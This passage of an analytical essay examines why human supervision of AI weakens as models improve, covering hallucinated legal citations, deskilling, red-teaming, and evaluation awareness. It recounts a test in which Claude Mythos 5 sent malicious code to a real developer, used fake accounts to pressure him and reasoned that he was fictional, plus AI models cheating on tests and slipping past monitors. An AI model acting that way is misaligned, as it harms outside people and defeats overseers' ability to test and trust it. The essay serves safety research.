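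The evidence is indirect, though. Users switch models at different times, and Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, so a small jump might not be visible. Turn length measures how long people let the agent work, and they could be reading its output closely throughout. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday. That decline probably had little to do with trust in the model.

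### Invented cases in court

People sometimes fail to catch even obvious AI errors in legal filings. In 2023, a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, calls this kind of false citation the best-known AI mistake in law. A lawyer can usually find it by looking up the case.

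Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, created and keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. The database contained 2,334 cases in November, when Robert (2026) profiled Charlotin in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most cases involve people representing themselves, who may not know how to check a citation, but some involve professionals. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries involving lawyers and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to mid-October.

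These cases count against the idea that weak models taught people to check well, which the worry about old habits takes for granted. The models of 2023 made frequent, obvious errors, yet some lawyers filed the output unread, and more did so after the Manhattan case had made the problem famous. These lawyers had no good habit for a stronger model to undermine. The database can't show how common they were, because a lawyer who looks up a false citation and deletes it never appears in a court decision.

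Some judges have noticed a shift towards subtler errors. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit wrote that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law (recounted in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A lawyer who checks only that a case exists would miss both kinds of error.

The database supports this only in part. Up to December 2025, invented citations were the most common type of error, followed by misrepresented precedents and false quotations, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026). Of the 50 most recent entries in early May 2026, 48 recorded a type of error, and 42 of those still included at least one invented source. The other six contained only false quotations or misrepresented cases. Four of the six were among the 17 entries for lawyers, and two were among the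 27 for people representing themselves. Perhaps lawyers have begun to check that cases exist but not that the quotations are real. The numbers are too small to be sure, and the entries cover a single fortnight, which is too short to show a trend.

Even after someone points out an error, people may correct only the part that is easy to see. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, Leiske v. Kidd, in which the defendants complained that a brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief without verifying the citations, and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. In an Oregon case, Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that depended on them. Both corrected briefs would have looked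 better to a reader checking for the usual signs of fabrication, although their legal arguments were no sounder.

### How quickly warning signs expire

Whether lawyers should still worry about invented cases depends on which models they use. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) found that the rate of invented citations did not fall steadily across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) also found no consistent decline, and adds that the burden of checking would grow even if the rate did fall.

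More recent models may have changed this. *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more* (Gubailovsky, TechInsider, 2026) reports on a Stanford project that retested 50 widely cited quirks of language models, which papers had described between late 2022 and late 2025. The researchers gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest models almost never invented references. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared, on average about 16 months after they were first described.

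This is some of the most direct evidence of how quickly a supervisor's cues can become outdated. A reviewer who memorised the known faults in 2024 would now be looking for many that no longer occur. But about 60% of the faults were still visible two years after publication, so discarding every old check at each upgrade would also be a mistake. The researchers reused the original prompts, so some faults may have disappeared only from the famous examples that developers knew about.

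Lawyers can also face something like a capability jump when they change products. *Commit or Abstain?* cites evaluations in which general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58% of legal queries. Specialised research tools, some sold as free of hallucinations, did so on 17% to 33%. A lawyer who switched to a specialised tool would see far fewer errors, but still enough to make checking necessary. Nobody appears to have measured whether lawyers check less after switching.

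### Counts without denominators

The number of court cases with AI errors seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth quarter up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and does not consider hallucinations a major problem in the courts.

The recent counts are probably incomplete. In late December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions. Excluding 2026 cases, the database's total is now 944, so about a quarter of those cases were added after that count. Similar additions could erase the 19% drop between the first and third quarters, and the fourth quarter's figure is even less reliable.

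Even a real drop would have more than one possible explanation. Suppose the same number of bad filings reached the courts, but judges and opposing lawyers caught 40% of them instead of 50%. The count would fall by a fifth, about as much as it did, while more errors went uncaught. A shift from invented cases to misquoted real ones could have this effect, because checking a quotation means finding and reading the decision. Incident collections are therefore least informative about errors that are hard to catch, which are the ones people worry about with stronger models.

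Calculating an error rate from the count requires knowing how many filings people prepared with AI. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 documented American cases with roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, or one in about 41,000. But most of the 40 million cases may have involved no AI, and Clio, which sells software to law firms, acknowledges that the count includes only errors that someone caught.

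Comparing generations of models is even harder. Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, but only 117 include the tool's name, and a name such as ChatGPT covers many models of very different ability. So the records can't show whether a lawyer who missed an invented case had just moved to a stronger model, had used the same one for years, or had never used AI before.

Anthropic's incident figures have a similar weakness. Its safety systems flagged some sessions from May and June 2026, and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This shows that harmful actions can get past people who are asked to approve them. But flagged sessions are unusual by definition, and Anthropic does not report what share of all sessions they were.

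Scientific papers allow a better count of the obvious errors that escape notice, because researchers can check every reference whether or not anyone has complained. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were invented. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Subtle errors would be much harder to count, since someone would have to compare each claim with the work it cites.

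### Losing the skill itself

People can also miss errors because they have lost the skill to recognise them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi expect extended use of AI to cause this loss, and the best-known evidence for it comes from medicine.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help doctors find polyps. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

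The fall is large, but the comparison was observational, and something else may have changed between the two periods. For instance, the centres carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period, so tiredness could have contributed. Three months also seems a short time for doctors who had each done over 2,000 colonoscopies to lose the skill. They may instead have grown used to the AI pointing out polyps and searched less actively when it was switched off, which would be closer to relaxed attention. If so, their detection rate should recover after a few days without AI, whereas a lost skill would take longer to rebuild.

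The study also measured how well doctors found polyps without AI, not how well they caught the AI's mistakes. But a doctor who finds fewer polyps alone will probably also notice fewer of those the AI misses.

Claude Code's records can't show whether its users are losing skill, since someone who can't recognise a dangerous command and someone who doesn't read it both click "approve". Researchers could tell these users apart with a variation on Anthropic's test, in which they warn some testers that one command in the session will be dangerous. Testers who had merely stopped reading should then catch it. Any who read every prompt and still approved the command would need training in what to look for.

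## Red-teaming and safety testing across model generations

AI companies and government institutes supervise models by testing them, usually before release and sometimes after. Much of this work is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave to find its faults before others do. Testers record some of their supervision habits as prompts, simulated tasks and scoring rules, while other habits are unwritten assumptions about what a model would never try. All of these habits come from experience with earlier models and can go out of date.

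### More effort for each fault

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022) found that models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew, while size made little difference to the other models tested. The study collected 38,961 attacks on Anthropic models of three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. Each size came in four versions: a plain language model, one prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, one that generated several answers and returned the least harmful, and one trained with RLHF. At least one safety method therefore worked better on larger models, within the range of sizes tested.

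The experiment also showed that a fixed test can mislead. People who could adapt their attacks found the prompted models about as easy to attack as the plain ones, although earlier tests with fixed questions had suggested that the prompt made models safer.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, draws on tests of more than 30 systems up to October 2025. For some kinds of harmful request, the effort experts needed to get past safeguards differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's testers took to find a universal jailbreak, a general way past a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours over several model generations.

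The testers still found vulnerabilities in every system, but finding them took much longer in the newer models. A tester who allowed one hour per model would have found a fault in the older models but perhaps none in the newer ones, and might have reported those as safe.

The time needed to find a jailbreak also depends on the attacker's tools. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The hours that experts needed in 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to how long an attacker would need now.

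### What a falling yield means

If a fixed test finds fewer faults in each new model, the models may have fewer faults, or the test may be detecting a smaller share of them. The number of faults found is the number that exist multiplied by the share the test can detect, so it isn't enough on its own to tell which of the two has fallen.

Testers can learn more by writing a new set of tests and running both sets on both models. The table uses invented numbers.

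| Model | Faults found by old tests | Faults found by new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 60 |
| New model, if it has fewer faults | 5 | 6 |
| New model, if the old tests have gone stale | 5 | 55 |

The testers have to write the new tests before trying them on either model, because tests developed from attacks on the new model would find more faults in it than in the old one.

Developers add to the ambiguity when they fix the faults testers report, because the faults that existing tests can find disappear first. Reusing the same test will then make the model look better than it is, even if nobody meant to train it to pass.

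The 40-fold difference in effort is ambiguous in the same way. If experts search at a steady rate and find faults at random, the better-defended model has a fortieth as many faults within their reach. But they may have spent most of the time discovering that their usual approaches no longer worked and developing a new one. They would then find a second fault much faster than the first, so recording the time taken to find each fault would help distinguish the two explanations.

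### When a model recognises the test

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can break that link. If a is the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, then

measured rate of misbehaviour = a × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs it treats as real use and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 9.8%, close to the 10% rate in real use. If its successor recognises 90% of tests and is otherwise identical, they will measure 1%, even though the successor misbehaves just as often in real use.

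Testers of early models could ignore this problem because *a* was close to zero. As *a* rises, the same testing routine becomes misleading. Agents can also look for clues about where they are. In April 2026, UK AISI described placing an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

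Recognising a simulation can distort the result in the other direction. A model that thinks its targets are fictional may do things to them that it wouldn't do to real people, so the test would overstate the danger. Models can also mistake real work for a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often models in OpenAI's internal deployment traffic showed signs of believing they were in a simulation.

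### An attack on a real developer

In late July 2026, AISI ran a routine test of hacking ability on several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off.

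In nine of its 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused and that AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action across all 122 runs, including those of other models.

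According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July, after the activity had gone on for about three days. The alert did not come from the test's results, which showed whether a model could solve the challenge but little about what it did along the way.

AISI had also relied on an assumption from earlier models and had not told the models to avoid manipulating people. Cyber Daily quotes AISI's explanation that, for models with alignment training, "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary". This supervision habit had seemed adequate until a stronger model arrived. The test conditions also contributed, because AISI had misconfigured the challenges so that they had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more drastic approaches.

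### What earlier tests had found

Earlier tests had picked up this kind of behaviour but not its severity. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic rated its conduct as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's and noted that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic called an earlier model, Mythos Preview, its best-aligned so far, but warned that it sometimes took "concerning actions to work around obstacles". A week before its security team noticed the transfers, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Even so, Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying that Mythos 5's activity was more extensive and severe than it had anticipated.

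In April, UK AISI tested four Claude models, including Mythos Preview, to see whether they would sabotage AI safety research. A good result on that test would be weak evidence of how a model treats a stranger who is preventing it from solving a problem.

Similar incidents had happened unnoticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during other tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and was discovered only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

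Automated monitors can also rely on outdated cues. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, in one of those incidents, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning presented its actions as acceptable. A monitor that looks for stated bad intent will miss a model whose reasoning concludes that its target is fictional.

Some of the justifications were very weak. When AISI asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 treated a settings file for an AI coding assistant as evidence against it in 90% of responses, although many human developers use such files. In 12% of responses, it took the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial. The arguments that AISI identified as clearly invalid all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make it acceptable to continue. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, though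 it lacked the details of Mythos 5's training that might explain it.

### Replaying the incident with other models

To find out what would have stopped Mythos 5, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. They took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test.

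With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet when asked directly with only about four additions, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. A section telling it not to attack reduced the number of attacks from 25 to 3. The instruction AISI had thought unnecessary might have prevented most of the harm, but it was not completely reliable.

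The gap between what a model says and what it does matters because asking a model what is acceptable is an easy and common test. This test may work reasonably well for a chatbot, which only produces answers. Five other models, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm. The result depends partly on the wording of the question, since the gap nearly disappeared for three of the five when they were asked whether the maintainer was real.

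The researchers then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common such attacks were. The table lists each developer's models roughly from oldest to newest and gives the share of runs in which each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
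| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |

Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 had seemed roughly comparable in Anthropic's general assessment, but they differed greatly here. Part of the difference may come from the set-up, because Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its working text in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often if it could have continued. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model stated that its tool results were fabricated.

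The later Claude models look far better, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards, it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement. In its own report, AISI says it can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

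Mythos 5.1 would have to recognise almost every test for this to explain the whole drop from 60% to 0.3%. Suppose it never attacked when it recognised a test, and otherwise attacked in 60% of runs, as Mythos 5 did overall. It would then have to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs to reach the measured rate of 0.3%. That is possible, since a model may recognise a test without writing this in its reasoning, but some real improvement seems more likely. The size of the improvement is much less certain. If Mythos 5.1 recognised 90% of the tests and never attacked in those, its rate in the others would be 3%, which is ten times the measured figure but still a twentieth of Mythos 5's.

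Even without this problem, 300 runs with no attacks would be consistent with a true attack rate as high as about 1%, by the rule of three. When Anthropic replayed a different Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took fewer harmful actions, but took them only after describing the setting as simulated. Newer models may therefore still make the mistake that led Mythos 5 to attack a real person, though less often.

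### Running out of tasks

A more basic problem for tests of ability is that models are outgrowing the tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on each task, running the model on the same tasks, and fitting a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human times. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If the model succeeds at nearly everything, that length is beyond most of the tasks, and the data hardly constrain the estimate.

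According to METR (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the limit of that set, as Cotra (2026) describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR estimated that the model could do tasks that take people about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours, most of a workday, to 66 hours, more than a work week.

METR has since added harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. Cotra had predicted in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, then decided in March, after the Opus 4.6 result, that this was much too conservative. The November figure is close to the January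 forecast. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but it shows how much one noisy measurement can change an expert's opinion.

The growth rate of models' time horizons is easier to establish than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. Someone deciding whether a particular model can do something dangerous needs to know its horizon, which is the less reliable estimate.

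Harder tasks also require a lot of skilled work. Timing three people on each of 50 tasks that take 27 hours would require about 4,000 hours, and at the current pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would double before many testers could finish. Computing limits chosen for weaker models cause a further problem. UK AISI found that raising the usual limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured ability and how fast the field appears to move. A limit that was ample for an old model may therefore lead testers to underestimate a new one.

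Work without a checkable answer is harder still to evaluate, because people have to judge it. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The judges can still tell that such work falls short. Once models approach the judges' ability, a good score could mean that the work is good or that the judges missed its flaws.

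### The sharp left turn

Some researchers make the much stronger claim that safety methods that work on weak models will fail once AI abilities become general enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out this view in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He argues that developers can't safely train a system by letting it do catastrophic things and correcting it afterwards. They have to train and test it where failure is survivable, then hope that its good behaviour carries over to situations where failure would be catastrophic.

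Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect that safety testing on weaker models won't carry over to more capable ones. Some problems may not appear in weaker systems at all. A system that can't deceive its operators has little reason to try, so tests for deception would find nothing until it can. Many of the conditions that safety methods depend on may also fail at once when ability grows rapidly. Ability may generalise further than good aims do, because experience corrects false beliefs in every field but does not correct bad goals in the same way. If the first failure at a dangerous level of ability is fatal, nobody will be able to fix the method and try again.

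Nate Soares, then head of the same institute, called this transition the "sharp left turn" in a 2022 essay and compared it to human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants. As human intelligence became general, people learned to do things their ancestors never could, including preventing pregnancy. Their abilities carried over to the new circumstances, but the aim natural selection had optimised for did not.

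Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that people may have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but argued that they can learn useful things beforehand by producing failures in weaker systems, studying them and seeing which remedies work. He also expected AI to speed up research gradually, rather than suddenly become able to improve itself.

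Christiano considered natural selection a weak analogy for training because developers deliberately shape a model, and he thought animal breeding was a closer one. He argued that if careful breeders had selected people for friendliness over many generations, the trait would probably have survived across today's range of human abilities, though it might still fail far beyond that range. He also warned that developers can build powerful systems without having solved the problem, because nothing forces them to solve it first.

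The main question is whether the failures of strong systems appear earlier in weaker ones, in a form that people can recognise and study. Reassuring test results from weak systems do little to settle this, because both sides expect them and disagree about what happens as systems become more capable.

AISI's simulations give Yudkowsky's side some support. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, their reasoning mostly cited practical barriers rather than harm or the limits of the task. Their low attack rates may therefore partly reflect limited ability. The rates rose sharply in the next models, to 60% for Mythos 5 and to 7% and then 32% for OpenAI's models. Järviniemi and colleagues also suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. That would be a small example of ability extending further than good aims, but they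 could not test this explanation because they did not know how Anthropic trained the model.

Other evidence fits Christiano's reply better. In 2022, RLHF worked better on larger models, and the best safeguards later took more effort to get past. Mythos 5's attack failed, researchers could replay it, and within months the measured rate fell to 1% or less in the later Claude models. METR's overall trend in ability has also been fairly steady, though this evidently does not rule out a jump in one kind of misbehaviour. Evaluation awareness weakens this case considerably, because learning from failure requires tests that can show whether a remedy worked.

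None of these models was capable enough to test the strongest claim, because people could still stop them and examine what had happened. Opus 4.8, the weaker model, did show the same behaviour in 8% of simulated runs, but AISI built those simulations after the incident. Testing Opus 4.8 beforehand would have given early warning only to someone who already knew what to test for.

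## Trials of ways to keep checking effective

Seeing a machine fail seems to protect people more than being told it can fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with a version of the simulated life-support system that Manzey and colleagues later used. The system's automated aid raises an alarm when something breaks and diagnoses the fault.

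The researchers warned all 24 engineering students that the aid could fail, and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter made sure they knew about these misses. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which it missed two faults and, at the very end, gave one wrong diagnosis. The results exclude one student who did not follow the instructions.

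| | Warned only | Warned and had seen missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |

The groups were small, but the gap between them at the first missed alarm was very large. It had nearly disappeared by the second, probably because the warned group had by then seen for themselves that the aid could fail.

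The training did not make students check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Students in both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74% of all students accepted the one that was wrong. In an earlier experiment, also with 24 people, those who saw wrong diagnoses in training did check later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard a warning, but they watched the system no more closely when no alarm was sounding. In both experiments, people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had tended to check less, though about a fifth of those who accepted it in the later experiment had opened every reading they needed.

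Practice with failures therefore helps people stay attentive, but only to the kind of failure they practised on. A company that trained its reviewers on an old model's mistakes might make them more watchful for errors the new model rarely makes, so it would need fresh examples after each upgrade. It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. The students trained and took the test on the same day, and in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the benefit of a visible failure may have faded after one correct task.

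### Planting errors

Airports test X-ray screeners throughout their working lives with threat image projection, in which the machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag, then shows whether the screener caught it. The added images make threats seem more common, give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and let airports measure each screener's detection rate. At many airports, an EU regulation requires screeners who catch too few of these images to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

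Few other remedies for missing rare targets have worked in the laboratory. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including having two people search together and making people respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images, so later researchers have tried spreading out the known targets.

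*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports several such experiments. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that contained a T, and gave feedback on those, the students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms.

In the second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, students got better at finding Ts but not Os. A third experiment, which tracked the eye movements of 32 people, suggests why. Planted targets raised the detection rate from 68% to 76%, but people did not look at more letters before giving up. Instead, they looked first at letters resembling the target that researchers had planted most often.

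So seeded errors may mostly change where people look. If a company planted invented function names in the work of a model that no longer invents them, it would teach its reviewers to look for outdated errors. Unrelated targets don't help either. In a baggage experiment described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a water bottle that appeared in 44% of searches did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%.

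The same paper tested planted targets as a replacement for having two people read every mammogram. In its more realistic experiment, which used simulated tumours, planted targets raised both the detection rate and the number of false alarms. People had become more willing to report a tumour but did not clearly get better at telling tumours from harmless spots.

That trade can be a bad one. In the earlier worked example, the supervisor's AI system makes subtle errors in 1% of its outputs. Planting ten errors for every 100 real outputs would raise the overall share of errors to 10%. If the supervisor adopted the threshold that suits 10%, they would catch 90% of the real errors instead of 14%, but would also flag 62% of the correct work. Missed errors and false alarms would waste about 32 hours per 100 real outputs, up from 10. Planting errors makes more sense when a missed error does much more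 damage than the reviewer allows for, or when the reviewer has stopped reading.

Planted errors can also measure how well reviewers check, even if they change nobody's behaviour. A clean record could mean that the system is good or that the reviewer is inattentive, and the share of planted errors caught can help distinguish the two. If a team catches 40% of the planted errors and also finds six real ones, there were probably about 15 real errors, nine of which the team missed. This estimate assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find.

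*EduPanel* (2026) used this method on experts checking an AI system that scores teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They did not always act on the errors they noticed. They revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error, hardly more than the 17% they revised after a correct output.

### When people can spot the plants

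Some screeners say they recognise projected threats because the images look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 images from one European airport. After a correction for sampling, 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the threat appeared among loose items in a tray and 8% when it appeared inside a bag.

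The flaws appear to have had only a small effect on how many threats screeners missed. In a follow-up study, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had another 83 screeners search the same images. Threats at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to find, but those that seemed to pass through another object were not. The researchers estimate that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate for projected threats would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

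Realistic errors may be harder to plant in text or code. A bug added by hand to an agent's program could stand out by its style or show up in the file's edit history. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a researcher planted 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and the first set was far too easy for the models. To make harder ones, the researcher deleted information from the papers as well as inserting mistakes. Planted errors can go out of date as models improve, so someone has to keep updating them.

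### Paying reviewers to find planted errors

Planted errors also offer a way round the contracting paradox, in which paying reviewers for correct final outputs becomes ruinously expensive as AI errors become rare. Yin and colleagues propose paying for planted errors instead:

1. For each task, the employer decides at random, with probability ρ, whether to make the AI's output wrong on purpose.
2. The reviewer receives the output without knowing whether the employer has tampered with it.
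3. If the reviewer corrects a planted error, the employer, who already knows the right answer, pays a bonus b.
4. Any output could carry a bonus, so the reviewer has a reason to check them all.

In the earlier example, a check cost $2 in effort and caught 80% of errors, so at a 1% error rate the employer had to pay $250 per correct output. If the employer instead plants errors in 5% of outputs, the bonus for catching one has to be at least 2/(0.05 × 0.8), or $50. The employer pays it on 4% of outputs, which averages $2 per output, plus the cost of planting the errors. These amounts would be the same if the AI were wrong only 0.1% of the time.

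Yin and colleagues let the reviewer choose any level of effort e. The reviewer stops adding effort once a little more would cost as much as it brought in:

ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here μ(b) is how much the reviewer values the bonus, q′(e) is how much a little more effort raises the detection rate, and c′(e) is the cost of that extra effort. In the paper's simplest case, the detection rate equals e, the cost of effort is e²/2 and the reviewer values the bonus at exactly b, so the formula reduces to e = ρb. If errors are planted in 5% of tasks and the bonus is 10 units, the reviewer catches half of all errors. The AI's own error rate does not appear in the formula.

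Yin and colleagues have so far tested their method only in simulations on survey and protein data, where it cut the budget needed for a given precision by roughly 70% to 80%. The simulated workers put in exactly as much effort as the formula predicts, so an employer might save much less with real workers.

The scheme is also more vulnerable than airport screening to planted errors that are recognisable. A reviewer who can tell which errors are planted can collect every bonus and ignore the rest of the work, and a larger bonus makes it more tempting to learn how. Paying for real errors as well would help a little, although these are assumed to be rare. Before anyone uses the output, the employer also has to remove any planted errors the reviewer missed. The method counters relaxed attention by giving people a reason to look, but it doesn't help a reviewer who looks hard in the wrong place,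 except perhaps by revealing the problem.

### Showing reviewers where to look

Better displays should help with stale cues, because a reviewer who can see what an agent assumed needs to guess less about where it went wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tried this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent operates a web browser and displays a record of its steps.

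The researchers first watched 12 people use the existing display. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and made one up. Only three of those users noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

The researchers then tried three kinds of summary on 12 people, most of whom had taken part before. People correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. People's explanations suggest that they often accepted a wrong answer because the steps leading to it looked sensible, which may be why the flowchart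 did worst.

For the last study, the researchers built the list into the full record, linked each item to the relevant screenshot, and compared this version with the standard display. Twelve new people judged four answers with each display. Half of the answers were wrong. The first two rows of the table are derived from the paper's averages and do not appear in the paper itself.

| | Standard display | New display |
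|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but the whole gain came from two fewer false alarms. With the new display, people caught errors faster but didn't catch more of them, and they were more confident when they were wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements added to this confidence. The marks relied on the agent's own account of its work, so they could appear beside requirements it had not met.

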